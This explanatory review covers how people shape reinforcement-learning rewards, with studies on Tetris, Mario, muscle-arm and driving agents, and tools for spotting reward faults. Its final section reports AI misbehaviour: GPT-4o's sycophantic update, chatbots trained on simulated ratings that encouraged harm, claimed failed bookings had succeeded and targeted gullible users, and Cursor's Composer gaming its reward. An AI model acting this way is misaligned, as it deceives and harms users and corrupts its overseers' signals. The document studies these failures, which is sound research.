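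The software gave most weight to the last few moves when it measured how often students gave feedback, which may have caused some of the trouble. If a student had responded to every move and then skipped one, the measured frequency fell from 100% to 20%. Yet the instructions asked students to reward or punish the agent only if they felt it was necessary. A student who said nothing because the agent was playing well would then have seen it start to play badly.

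In a separate experiment, Knox and colleagues told 27 students that the agent was learning from their feedback and 30 others that they were criticising a recording. The agents were learning in both groups. The two groups gave similar amounts of feedback and their agents performed similarly, with a statistical comparison favouring "no difference" by more than four to one on both measures. People can apparently give useful judgements without knowing that they are teaching, at least when the task is as familiar as Tetris.

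### Leaderboards

A leaderboard gives users a further reason to continue by comparing their agent with other people's agents, while a score chart compares it only with its own past. Li, Hung and colleagues (2014) tested the idea with 85 people on Facebook in *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*. One group had no chart, a second had a score chart, and a third had the chart and a leaderboard showing their friends and everyone else who used the app. The fourth group had both and also received Facebook notifications about their rank when they weren't training.

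People with a leaderboard trained for longer and gave more feedback, and their agents appeared to play better. Notifications raised the average training time further but lowered the median, so a few people must have trained for a very long time. The notifications didn't improve the agents.

People who moved the mouse over the leaderboard more often also had better agents, with correlations of about 0.7 in both leaderboard groups. This doesn't show that looking at the leaderboard helped, because people with agents near the top have more reason to look, and those who train for longer have more chances to do so.

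The largest test was at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained agents to play Infinite Mario, a version of Super Mario. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues published the first results in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (2016) and the full study in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Members of a family or group of friends each trained their own agent in the same room for up to 15 minutes. Everyone had a score chart. Of the 498 people whose data the researchers kept, 289 also had a leaderboard with the names, latest scores and ranks of the others in their group.

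The researchers also told about half of the participants that their facial expressions would help to train the agent. Only the key presses trained it, but the team used recordings of participants' faces to study whether software could predict a key press from an expression. It succeeded 78% of the time for participants who had both a leaderboard and the instruction to use their expressions, and 66% of the time for those who had neither.

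Agents trained with a leaderboard performed significantly better (p = 0.035), but their trainers didn't clearly give more feedback. The 2016 paper reports an increase early in training, which the full study describes as a nonsignificant trend. If the leaderboard did help, it may have made people more careful rather than more active. The evidence is also weaker than the number of participants suggests, because people competing in the same room affect one another's results.

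Both papers also report that competition helped the best trainers most. However, the researchers grouped people by the game level their agents had reached, which is itself a result of the training. A leaderboard that moved some agents up a level would also change who counted as a good trainer, so the finding is weak evidence about whom a leaderboard would help.

The museum study also shows how a score can differ from what users want. Mario earned 100 points for finishing a level, 1 for each coin or monster, and nothing for picking up a mushroom. He lost 10 points for dying and 0.01 for every moment that passed. Trainers soon taught him to run to the right, which earned the most points. According to the researchers, many then tried to teach him more complicated behaviors, such as collecting mushrooms. This required him to stop or turn back, and the agents' scores fell.

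These people saw their scores fall on the chart and continued anyway, so users don't always try to maximize the score. A trainer who wanted Mario to collect mushrooms might have been succeeding while the score fell. The reverse is more dangerous, because a user whose agent scores well but does the wrong thing has no reason to look further.

### What novices did with MyoInteract

The displays in the Tetris and Mario studies were simple, and the researchers had chosen the score. *MyoInteract* (2026) goes further by letting users set the reward themselves and then follow its parts during training. The agent is a simulated person who moves an arm with 26 muscles to point at targets and press buttons. Its reward has four parts:

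- a penalty for the distance between the fingertip and the targets that remain
- a bonus for each target reached
- a bonus for finishing the whole sequence
- a penalty for muscular effort

Moving a slider changes the weight of one part of the reward, and the equation on the screen updates. During training, the tool plots each part of the reward separately, along with the success rate for each target. It can also map the places the arm fails to reach. After training, it plays videos of the trained agent from two camera positions.

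These charts can reveal problems that a single total would hide. If the effort penalty is too large, the agent may learn to hardly move, and the separate plots would show the penalty shrinking while the bonuses stay flat. If only the fourth target has a low success rate, that target may be out of reach. Training is also fast enough for users to act on what they see. A standard pointing task took 36 minutes to train, compared with 6.9 hours for an earlier system on the same computer.

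Twelve researchers and practitioners in human-computer interaction, eight of them novices in reinforcement learning, tried the tool in a two-hour workshop. After a 20-minute tutorial that covered reward design, they had 15 minutes to set up a task and start training. They could start from a ready-made example if they changed at least two settings. All twelve completed a training run, which took 20 to 60 minutes, and then spent about five minutes looking at the charts and videos.

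The workshop showed that novices could set up a task, start the training and get a trained agent within one session. The other results are self-reported. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants on average rated the ease of defining a task at 3.58, training the agent at 3.75, following its progress at 3.42 and judging the result at 3.75. Eight of the twelve said they were satisfied with the agent.

Participants suggested changes, such as different reward weights, but the workshop didn't include a second run to try them. It also had no comparison group with fewer charts, and nobody independently checked whether the agents did what participants intended. The study therefore can't show whether the charts helped anyone find a fault or choose a better reward.

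Judging by their comments, participants seem to have found the videos more useful than the numbers. Several called the videos an intuitive way to judge the agent, and some wanted to reduce its jittery movements, which the charts didn't measure. One participant would have preferred "way less metrics" and a better explanation of each. Others suggested keeping to a few core measures such as loss and accuracy. That would simplify the screen, but a user could easily take a falling loss as a sign that the agent is doing the right thing, when it shows only that the learning algorithm is fitting its data.

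### A rising curve for the wrong reward

MyoInteract warns that badly balanced weights can produce unintended behaviour. It also advises users to stop a run if the reward curve stays flat early on, because the task or the reward is probably set up wrongly. This is sensible, but a rising curve doesn't show that the set-up is right, because it measures only how well the agent does by the reward the user specified, and it can rise just as well when that reward is wrong.

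Total reward can rise even when the behaviour hasn't changed. If an arm reaches four targets and earns a bonus of 5 for each, it scores 20 points. If the user doubles the bonus and trains again, the same movements score 40. A novice comparing the two reward curves could conclude that the second agent is twice as good. The success rate for each target avoids this problem because the reward weights don't affect what counts as reaching a target. Similarly, the number of lines cleared in Tetris was a safe measure because trainers could raise it only by improving the agent's play.

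Separate reward components help with some faults, but they can include only what the user thought to reward. Three agents from earlier examples show the difference:

| What the agent learned | Total reward | Separate components | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| To hold the coffee forever for the points | Rises | "Coffee delivered" stays near zero | The robot stands still with the cup |
| To hide dirt under a rug | Rises | All look good, because none counts deliveries to the bin | The fault is visible if the user notices the rug |
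| To place a robot hand so that it seems to grasp an object | Rises | All look good | The video repeats the illusion from the same camera angle |

A more useful display would compare the reward with something that doesn't depend on it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a number for this, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person first says which clip is better in each of several pairs. The software then works out which clip in each pair the reward scores higher. Without ties, the coefficient is

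(pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

If the reward agrees with the person on 12 of 15 pairs, the result is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. Complete agreement gives 1 and complete disagreement gives −1. The user gets this score before training begins, unlike a reward curve.

In the first test, 11 people chose between ready-made reward functions for a small simulated task. Seeing the coefficient raised their success rate at picking a working reward function by 41%, and 82% preferred having it to seeing the reward functions alone.

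Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Eleven specialists adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers had compared pairs of clips and chosen the better one in each, and the specialists had to find weights that gave the chosen clips the higher total reward. Five specialists saw the total reward of each clip, so they could check the pairs one by one. The other six also saw the coefficient, which changed whenever they altered a weight.

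Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it (p = 0.042). The group with the coefficient also reported a workload about 30% lower. But the reported spread of the results implies that one of the five people without the coefficient wrote a reward that worked almost every time, while the other four wrote rewards that almost never worked. If one more person in that group had written a reward that worked almost every time, the group's average would have doubled.

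All 11 specialists had a master's degree or a doctorate and used reinforcement learning in their work. Even with the coefficient, they changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. A non-expert may not have the patience for this, or know which weight to change. Muslimani and colleagues also conclude that adjusting weights by hand takes too much work, and they then have software find the reward that best matches the choices.

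The coefficient also depends on which clips are used. If no clip shows a robot hiding dirt under a rug, a reward that permits hiding could still score a perfect 1. Users might also adjust the weights until the coefficient is high on those 15 pairs, without asking whether the pairs cover what matters. Some Tetris trainers seem to have done something similar with the uncertainty bar.

A tool could reduce both risks by asking the user to judge new clips of the agent as it learns, especially those with the highest reward, before showing any score. It could then plot these judgements beside the reward curve. If the reward kept rising while the user liked each new set of clips less, the user would have a clear reason to stop training and examine the reward. For the robot hand, the tool would also have to show the clips from a second camera angle, as MyoInteract does with its final videos.

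## Finding and correcting unwanted behaviour

A user who stops training because the agent is doing something unwanted still has to put it right. Suppose a tidying robot earns a point for each toy that its camera no longer sees on the floor. Repair takes four steps:

1. Notice the fault. The floor is clear, but half the toys are under the sofa.
2. Find the cause. The reward counts a hidden toy as a tidy one.
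3. Change the part responsible. The user could reward toys in the box instead.
4. Check that nothing else has broken. The robot might now take toys out of the box so that it can earn points for putting them back.

A user who wrongly blames a robot's grip for a fault will change the wrong thing, and one who watches the robot only in the living room may miss a new fault in the bedroom. Users can also miss a fault because the reward curve is rising. The block-based tool that Ayalew and colleagues tested had no features to help users find faults.

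### Trial and error by experts

Specialists mostly change the reward, train the agent again and see whether it behaves better. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 specialists and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

The researchers studied the results in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. Eating prevents hunger for one step, but the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At every step, it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

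The researchers first tested 5,196 reward functions by computer while changing the settings of the learning algorithm. One gave the agent 0.1 when it was fed and not thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Averaged over training, agents using this function were fed for about 47 of the 200 steps with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 6 with 0.99. The ranking of the reward functions under one setting barely predicted their ranking under another. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12.

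Changing the algorithm could matter just as much. Agents trained with another reward function stayed fed for about 28 steps under one standard algorithm and about 3 under another. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfit when it works in one set-up but fails in others. An update to a packaged tool's learning algorithm could therefore bring back a fault that the user had already fixed.

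Thirty experts, mostly research students at four US universities, then had an hour each to train the best agent they could. They chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud.

| What the researchers observed | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| The final reward was wrong when food and water were in opposite corners | 53% (16 of 30) |
| The final reward was wrong even when they were in adjacent corners | 17% (5 of 30) |
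| The expert had tried another reward that did better with a standard algorithm | 68% (15 of 22) |
| The expert judged how good each situation was in itself | 83% |
| The expert mentioned how rewards add up over time | 30% |
| The expert added extra rewards or penalties that the agent didn't need | 97% |

Here "wrong" means that even an agent with the best policy for that reward would spend less time fed than it could have. The 68% covers experts who tried several reward functions and ended with one that worked in the easy layout. It probably overstates the problem, because an earlier reward function had to beat the final one by only four fed steps per episode, with any one of three algorithms, and the researchers didn't test the algorithm the expert had chosen. But some losses were large. One expert gave up a reward function that averaged about 28 fed steps with one of the algorithms for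 another that averaged 0.2.

The most common cause of wrong rewards was treating the four numbers as scores for how good each situation is. One expert gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for both hungry and thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the order of the scores looks sensible.

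A rough calculation for the hardest layout, where the food is nine steps from the water, shows why. The agent earns about 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way to the food and 10 while it eats, since thirst returns after about ten steps. It then loses 9 on the way back, which leaves 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Staying at the water earns at least 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step, so the agent never goes to eat.

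Trial and error didn't reliably expose such mistakes. The layout changed at random each time an expert trained an agent, so a good result might have been due only to an easy layout. The experts could also change the reward, algorithm and settings at once, and when they did, they couldn't tell from a better score which change had helped.

The study included no novices, so it doesn't show how often they make errors. Still, a simpler interface wouldn't have prevented the experts' main mistake, which was to judge the agent's behaviour at each moment without considering the total reward it would accumulate. Booth and colleagues compare this to Knox and Stone's finding that non-experts do the same when they reward an agent live. If training in reinforcement learning doesn't remove this habit, there is little reason to expect beginners to do better by trial and error.

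### Asking why, then editing the answer

*Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) presents a tool that helps users find the cause of unwanted behaviour before they change anything. The agent plays a version of Super Mario. When Mario does something unwanted, the user pauses the game, goes back to the moment the behaviour started, and asks a "Why did?" or "Why didn't?" question about an action.

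In one case, Mario ran straight into an enemy when there were coins above him. The explanation listed the two features of the scene most closely linked to the choice and included the statement "it is certain that it's safe performing action RunRight". It also gave the agent's short-term goal, moving right, which the software finds by simulating the next two seconds and checking which part of the reward has the largest total. A user who asked why Mario didn't jump would learn that he would have jumped if a pipe had been in front of him.

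This explanation makes the cause much clearer. The agent's estimates wrongly treat running as safe, so the user doesn't have to guess whether it was after the coins. The user then corrects the explanation itself, using menus to choose the features that matter, a better action and a goal. From this the software makes a patch:

1. It builds a small training level from situations that fit the user's description.
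2. In this level, only the goal that the user chose earns a reward.
3. Mario starts with the suggested action. After that he mostly follows his old policy, but acts at random 20% of the time, and 5 percentage points more often after each failure.
4. Once he has reached the goal three times, the software calculates a new policy and copies it into every state that fits the description.

A patch takes between 5 and 30 seconds, so users can try it almost at once.

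Thirteen people who weren't experts in reinforcement learning tested the tool. Eight had a background in computer science, three in design and two in the humanities, and all had played Super Mario. The researchers designed a level in which Mario failed at three points: he ran into enemies, hit his head on a platform while trying to jump onto it, and jumped in circles forever when an enemy was trapped beside a pipe. Twelve of the 13 got Mario through the level, and repairing the three faults took 24.67 minutes on average. Eight participants said they had made every change they wanted.

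For comparison, the researchers trained eight new agents with altered rewards, which took three to seven hours each. Two still had all three faults. The other six had only the first fault, which the researchers think came from a wrong estimate of what would happen, not from the reward. If so, a user who kept adjusting the reward would not have been addressing the cause of that fault.

The study shows that non-experts can repair an agent with this tool, but the study had no comparison group that made patches without explanations. Most participants found the menus for choosing an action and a goal the most useful part, so fast retraining may have helped them more than knowing the cause of a fault. The three faults were also easy to notice because each one stopped Mario from finishing the level.

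Copying a patch into every matching state saves work but can cause new faults. If the user describes only an enemy a short distance ahead and tells Mario to jump on it, the patch will also apply when there is a cliff behind the enemy. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that patches with conflicting goals can also produce unwanted behaviour, and suggest letting users limit a patch to one place. The tool doesn't check for such side effects, so users have to replay the level and watch for them.

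### Marking the bad part of a run

Some faults can't be traced to a single moment. One lane change by a self-driving car is harmless, but four in a few seconds are not. ITERS, a method from Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, therefore lets the user criticise a whole stretch of behaviour:

1. The agent trains for 10,000 or 20,000 steps on the reward it has.
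2. The software shows the ten runs that scored best on that reward.
3. The user marks where an unwanted stretch begins and ends, and says what was wrong with it by pointing to a feature, pointing to the actions, or writing a rule.
4. The software makes 10,000 variations of the stretch. It keeps what the user called important and randomises the rest.
5. A neural network learns from these to predict how often the user has marked behaviour of this kind.
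6. The agent trains again, with a penalty added to its reward.

The penalty is λ times the predicted number of marks, where λ sets how strongly the user's criticism counts. In the simplest test, an agent had to walk to a goal. It lost 1 point for each step forward, gained 1 for arriving, and lost none for turning. If the goal is four steps ahead, walking there scores −4 + 1 = −3 and turning on the spot scores 0, so the agent turns forever.

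Suppose the user has marked four turns in a row three times and λ is 0.1. Each further step of spinning now carries a penalty of 0.3, so after ten such steps the agent has lost as much reward as it would by walking to the goal. The explanation also keeps the penalty from discouraging the agent from going left, as a penalty on every turn would. This agent can only turn clockwise, so it needs three turns to go left, and the penalty applies only to four in a row.

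ITERS needed an average of 3 marked stretches in this task. It needed 4.34 to stop a shop's ordering agent from placing more than five orders a week, and 123.33 to reduce lane changes on a simulated highway, where the unwanted behaviour could take many more forms. In each task, the corrected agent behaved about as well as one trained on the right reward.

A program supplied all of this feedback. In the highway task, it marked every stretch of five steps with more than two lane changes. A tired person wouldn't mark them all. For the ordering agent, it supplied a rule, written in a database-style notation, that counts the orders in a week. Someone who can write such a rule could probably have put the penalty into the reward from the start.

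The value of λ matters as well. On the highway, values of 0.5 and 1 were too weak and 2 worked, while in the walking task 0.2 did worse than 0.1. Gajcin and colleagues found these values by trying several and comparing the results with the true reward, which a real user doesn't have. Users of a household tool based on ITERS would be back to trial and error, this time in choosing λ.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, take more care to leave the rest of the reward intact. Their software keeps the user's reward function and learns a correction to add to it. The user compares runs of the newly trained agent with runs of a reference agent, such as an older version. Where the original reward already ranks the runs as the user does, the software keeps the correction close to zero. Where the rankings differ,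 it tends to take points from the worse run rather than give points to the better one, because most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too generous.

This can protect a bad reward at first. A user may prefer a robot that pushes toys under the sofa to one that does nothing. The written reward ranks them the same way, so the software may leave the points for hiding toys uncorrected. The method therefore gradually relaxes its two preferences. In tests on known cases of reward hacking, it did at least as well as the alternatives with far fewer comparisons, but a program made the comparisons in these tests too.

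### Comparing a reward with a ranking

The trajectory alignment coefficient, which scores how well a reward agrees with a person's choices between clips, also works on a ranking of several behaviours. It is Kendall's tau again, and the full formula allows for ties:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

The person's ranking and the reward's ranking agree on P pairs and disagree on Q pairs. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's.

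*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* describes four ways a self-driving car could behave. A safe trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. The fourth is risky driving, which ends in a safe trip nine times in ten and a crash otherwise, so it earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average. The reward therefore ranks risky driving above staying parked, though most people would prefer the car to stay parked.

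Four behaviours make six pairs. The two rankings agree on five and disagree on one, so σ = (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6) = 0.67. Changing the penalty for a crash changes the result:

| Points for a crash | Value of the risky driver | Ranking compared with the parked car | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | Above | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 | Equal | 5 / √(6 × 5) = 0.91 |
| −100 | −1 | Below | 1 |

The coefficient counts every pair equally, so a value of 0.67 can result from a trivial mistake or from one that could kill someone. To repair the reward, the user also has to see which pair is wrong.

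The 11 people in the coefficient's first test were practitioners. They chose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, based on ones that Booth's experts had written, and used three different displays:

| Display | Better reward chosen | Workload (1–7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
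| With the coefficient and a chart of both rankings | 95% | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

The improvements in choices and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. Without the coefficient, 55% of the practitioners did no better than guessing. Most preferred the display with the chart, and one explained that it showed exactly which behaviours the reward had ranked differently.

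However, the test favoured the coefficient. The researchers told participants that a domain expert had ranked the 12 clips, but they had actually ranked them by the number of steps without hunger, the same measure they used to decide which reward function was better. The study therefore shows that practitioners can use a reliable score, but not how reliable the score is when a person ranks the clips and makes mistakes.

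Ranking clips also takes time, which the study didn't count. A few clips may be enough in a small environment. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 clips had a correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200, and using 25 clips raised this to 0.93. The clips have to show very different behaviours, and the researchers took theirs from agents at different stages of training.

The coefficient could let non-experts help repair a reward just by ranking clips, while a specialist or a program changes the numbers. Muslimani and colleagues built a version for programs, Soft-TAC, which trains a reward model to agree with people's choices. One careless choice adds at most 2 to its loss, however far apart the model scores the two clips, whereas the usual loss keeps growing with that gap. In three simulated tasks, reward models trained with Soft-TAC did as well as those trained with the usual loss, or better.

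### Laypeople who retrained a driving agent

The best evidence about beginners comes from a tool that doesn't use reinforcement learning. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) describes an agent that learns to drive a simulated racing car by imitation learning, copying the actions people demonstrate. The agent has no reward function, so reward hacking can't occur.

The user demonstrates driving with a game controller and can type instructions such as "slow down before turns". A language model turns the instructions into a short program that determines which features the agent uses and how they affect steering, speed and braking. The software adjusts the numbers in this program to match the demonstrations. It shows the user a summary of the agent's strategy in plain English, and the user can test the car from any point on the track. To correct a fault, the user adds or removes an instruction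 or a demonstration and trains the agent again.

Of the 34 participants, 29 had little or no experience of developing AI. Half of the group used this tool, and the other half could give only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. Each participant decided when the agent was good enough.

| Average speed of the trained agents | Advantage with instructions |
|---|---|
| Training track, normal start | 1.9 (not significant) |
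| Training track, unusual starts | 8.5 |
| Training track, with random errors in the controls | 11.0 |
| New tracks | 8.1 |

On the training track, agents in both groups averaged about 50. The last three differences were statistically significant, and people who could give instructions also used 44% less demonstration data. They rated the tool equally easy to use.

Participants didn't foresee the largest benefits. Those who gave instructions expected their agent to do better on the training track, but their expectations for new tracks weren't significantly higher than the other group's. The group without instructions had stopped when their agents drove well on the training track, although many of those agents were fragile on other tracks. A reinforcement-learning tool could avoid this by running such tests itself and showing the user the worst results.

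The strategy summary may also be worth copying. One summary mentioned a variable called "border" that measured how sharp a corner was, and the participant then told the agent to accelerate to full speed when the border value was below 0.4. Agents did worse when the language model wrote the program without the participants' instructions.

Demonstrations limit what this agent can learn. If a user says "go fast" but drives slowly, the agent learns that speed as fast. Zhu and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to let the agent exceed the user's skill. That would again require a reward, and an agent trained to score highly could follow the instructions and still do so in a way the user doesn't want.

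### Faults that nobody has noticed

A user can't begin to repair a fault without seeing it, and these aids differ in how much they help with that.

| Aid | How it could reveal a new fault | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive explanations | It depends on the user, who picks the moment to ask about | 13 non-experts |
| ITERS | It shows the top-scoring runs, where reward hacking is likely to appear | A program |
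| Trajectory alignment coefficient | A low score gives a warning, if the ranked clips include the fault | 11 practitioners in each of two studies |
| InterPReT | The user can start the car anywhere, but has to think of the right test | 34 people, mostly laypeople |

A search tool can help users look further. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai and Amir, 2025) describes one that lets a user ask for every clip in which a car starts behind another and ends up in front of it. An earlier paper, *ASQ-IT* (2023), reports that people with no training in logic could write and understand such searches, although some confused "behind" with "in front of" or ignored part of the search. Users found faulty behaviour more easily with the tool, but not straight away. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who only watched a selection of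 highlights made better first guesses about the agent. The search tool was more helpful than the highlights only when people used it to check their guesses.

Rachum's team also cites a study in which non-experts looked for the flaw in an agent that couldn't see its own ship in Space Invaders. The share who found it rose from 57% to 90% when participants saw how the scene would have to change for the agent to act differently.

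These results come from separate studies with different faults, and Rachum and colleagues know of none that compares several kinds of explanation on the same set. They plan to do this by breaking agents on purpose, for example with a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, and scoring each repair:

score = (repaired − broken) / (healthy − broken)

If a healthy agent earns 100, the broken one 20 and the repaired one 80, the repair has recovered 60 of the 80 lost points, for a score of 0.75. The score depends on the agent's performance on the whole task, so a repair that causes new damage scores lower. The researchers expect some explanations to lead to worse repairs than no explanation would, because they point to something true that isn't the cause. A language model will do the repairs, so the results may not apply to people.

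Software can also look for faults that the user hasn't thought to test for. Booth and colleagues cite a method that searches for environments where a reward function leads to the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer. In Hungry Thirsty, this could have helped at least 11 of the 30 experts, whose reward functions worked when food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were far apart. A household tool could run such a search, keep a record of every fault the user has corrected, and test the robot on all of them after each change.

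## Language models trained on user ratings and expert graders

The language model behind a chatbot is also an agent, and its actions are the words it writes. Far more people have helped train chatbots than robots. ChatGPT alone had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they could rate its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

### What happens to a thumbs-up

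A company first trains a language model on a large amount of text, then on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning usually comes last. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the model answers a prompt, several reward signals rate the answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

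A thumbs-up rates one answer the user has already read, but training needs a score for every new answer. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe one way to get these scores, which Meta tried for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained a second model to estimate the chance that a user would press thumbs-up after a given answer. The training resembles reward learning from comparisons of clips, except that the second model judges one answer at a time.

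A company can then combine this estimate with its other reward signals. In this constructed example, a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan:

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, according to the main reward signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Estimated chance of a thumbs-up | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Reward with 60% of the weight on quality | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Reward with 40% of the weight on quality | 0.56 | 0.62 |

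The same ratings are harmless with one set of weights and produce a flatterer with the other. The user never sees the weights.

People who press the rating button usually don't know that they are training an agent, and may only mean to say thank you. The company pools their ratings with everyone else's and gives the resulting model to all its users, so no rater sees an agent trained on their ratings alone. The players in Sophie's Kitchen gradually worked out which rewards helped because they could watch Sophie learn, but chatbot users can't watch the model learn from their ratings.

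### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to change the model's standing instructions because of this behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

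Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares the results with those from the old one. These users seemed to like the update. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

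The A/B test had an obvious weakness because OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs ratings, and the update had added a reward based on ratings of the same kind. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and testing. The robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object posed the same problem.

OpenAI's account establishes what the company changed, which tests it ran and how the model behaved, but is much less certain about the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they may have caused the problem. The company believed the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably made the shift larger. Its account doesn't mention retraining the model without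 the new thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal mattered. OpenAI's first statement also shows that the company had already been using thumbs ratings in training.

OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. People who had rated earlier answers therefore had no notice that the model was changing or that their ratings might have contributed. The company promised to announce even subtle updates, test for sycophancy before each release, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to delay its release.

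### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, isolated the effect of ratings by training a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, it talked to the simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. They tried four situations:

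| Situation | What tended to earn a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful | Support for the wish | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | No mention of the failure | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful | The user tries it and has a good experience | To leave out the dangers |
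| A user asks about politics | Strong agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared with Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Most people would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the first situation with only 2% of the simulated users doing so. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% seemed independent and gave sounder ratings. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the first group while giving the second appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't say that the users were gullible.

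An ordinary A/B test could easily miss this. If the chatbot harms only the 2%, then 980 of every 1,000 conversations are fine. The other 20 receive good ratings, so the average rating goes up.

As one of two safeguards, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data. This improved the chatbot's scores on public safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway. The models' scores for sycophancy and toxicity often stayed about the same after training, and any difference disappeared when 2% of users were vulnerable.

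The second safeguard was more effective. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed harmful conversations before training. None of the four versions of this filter was clearly the best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. GPT-4o-mini also measured most of the remaining harm, so harm it couldn't recognise could have escaped both the filter and the measurement.

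The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, and they describe the feedback in the third situation as unrealistic. The study therefore shows what training on bad ratings can do, but not how many real people give them. Testing this on real users would be expensive and, for advice about drugs or violence, hard to justify.

### Learning from live users

Companies do train on feedback from real users in less dangerous settings. Nie and colleagues found that their model for predicting thumbs-ups was unsuitable as a direct reward, partly because of when people press the button:

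- Users often gave no rating when a character asked a clarifying question, then pressed thumbs-up after the final answer. The model therefore preferred long answers to questions.
- Users often pressed thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when characters tend to flatter people and say good night. The model learned to favour flattery.
- The proportion of good ratings depended on the kind of chat, such as romantic role-play or requests for images. The model could therefore predict a rating from the kind of chat without judging the answer.

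Meta used comparisons by trained annotators as its main reward and used predicted thumbs-ups only to help choose example answers for another stage of training. Even this reward failed once, with version 12. A reward model rated that version's answers above the previous version's in 70.7% of cases from users' conversations, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But in a live test, people who used version 12 used it 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited weaknesses in the reward model, and they now treat a rate above 65% as a warning.

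Meta chose to judge success by engagement, meaning how often and how much people used the characters. But a user who talks to a character every night may not be glad they do.

Companies can also train models on the behavior of users who don't rate anything. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, with reward signals based on what users do after it responds. Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

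Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, the agent began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward to fix this after monitoring showed that the agent was making fewer edits.

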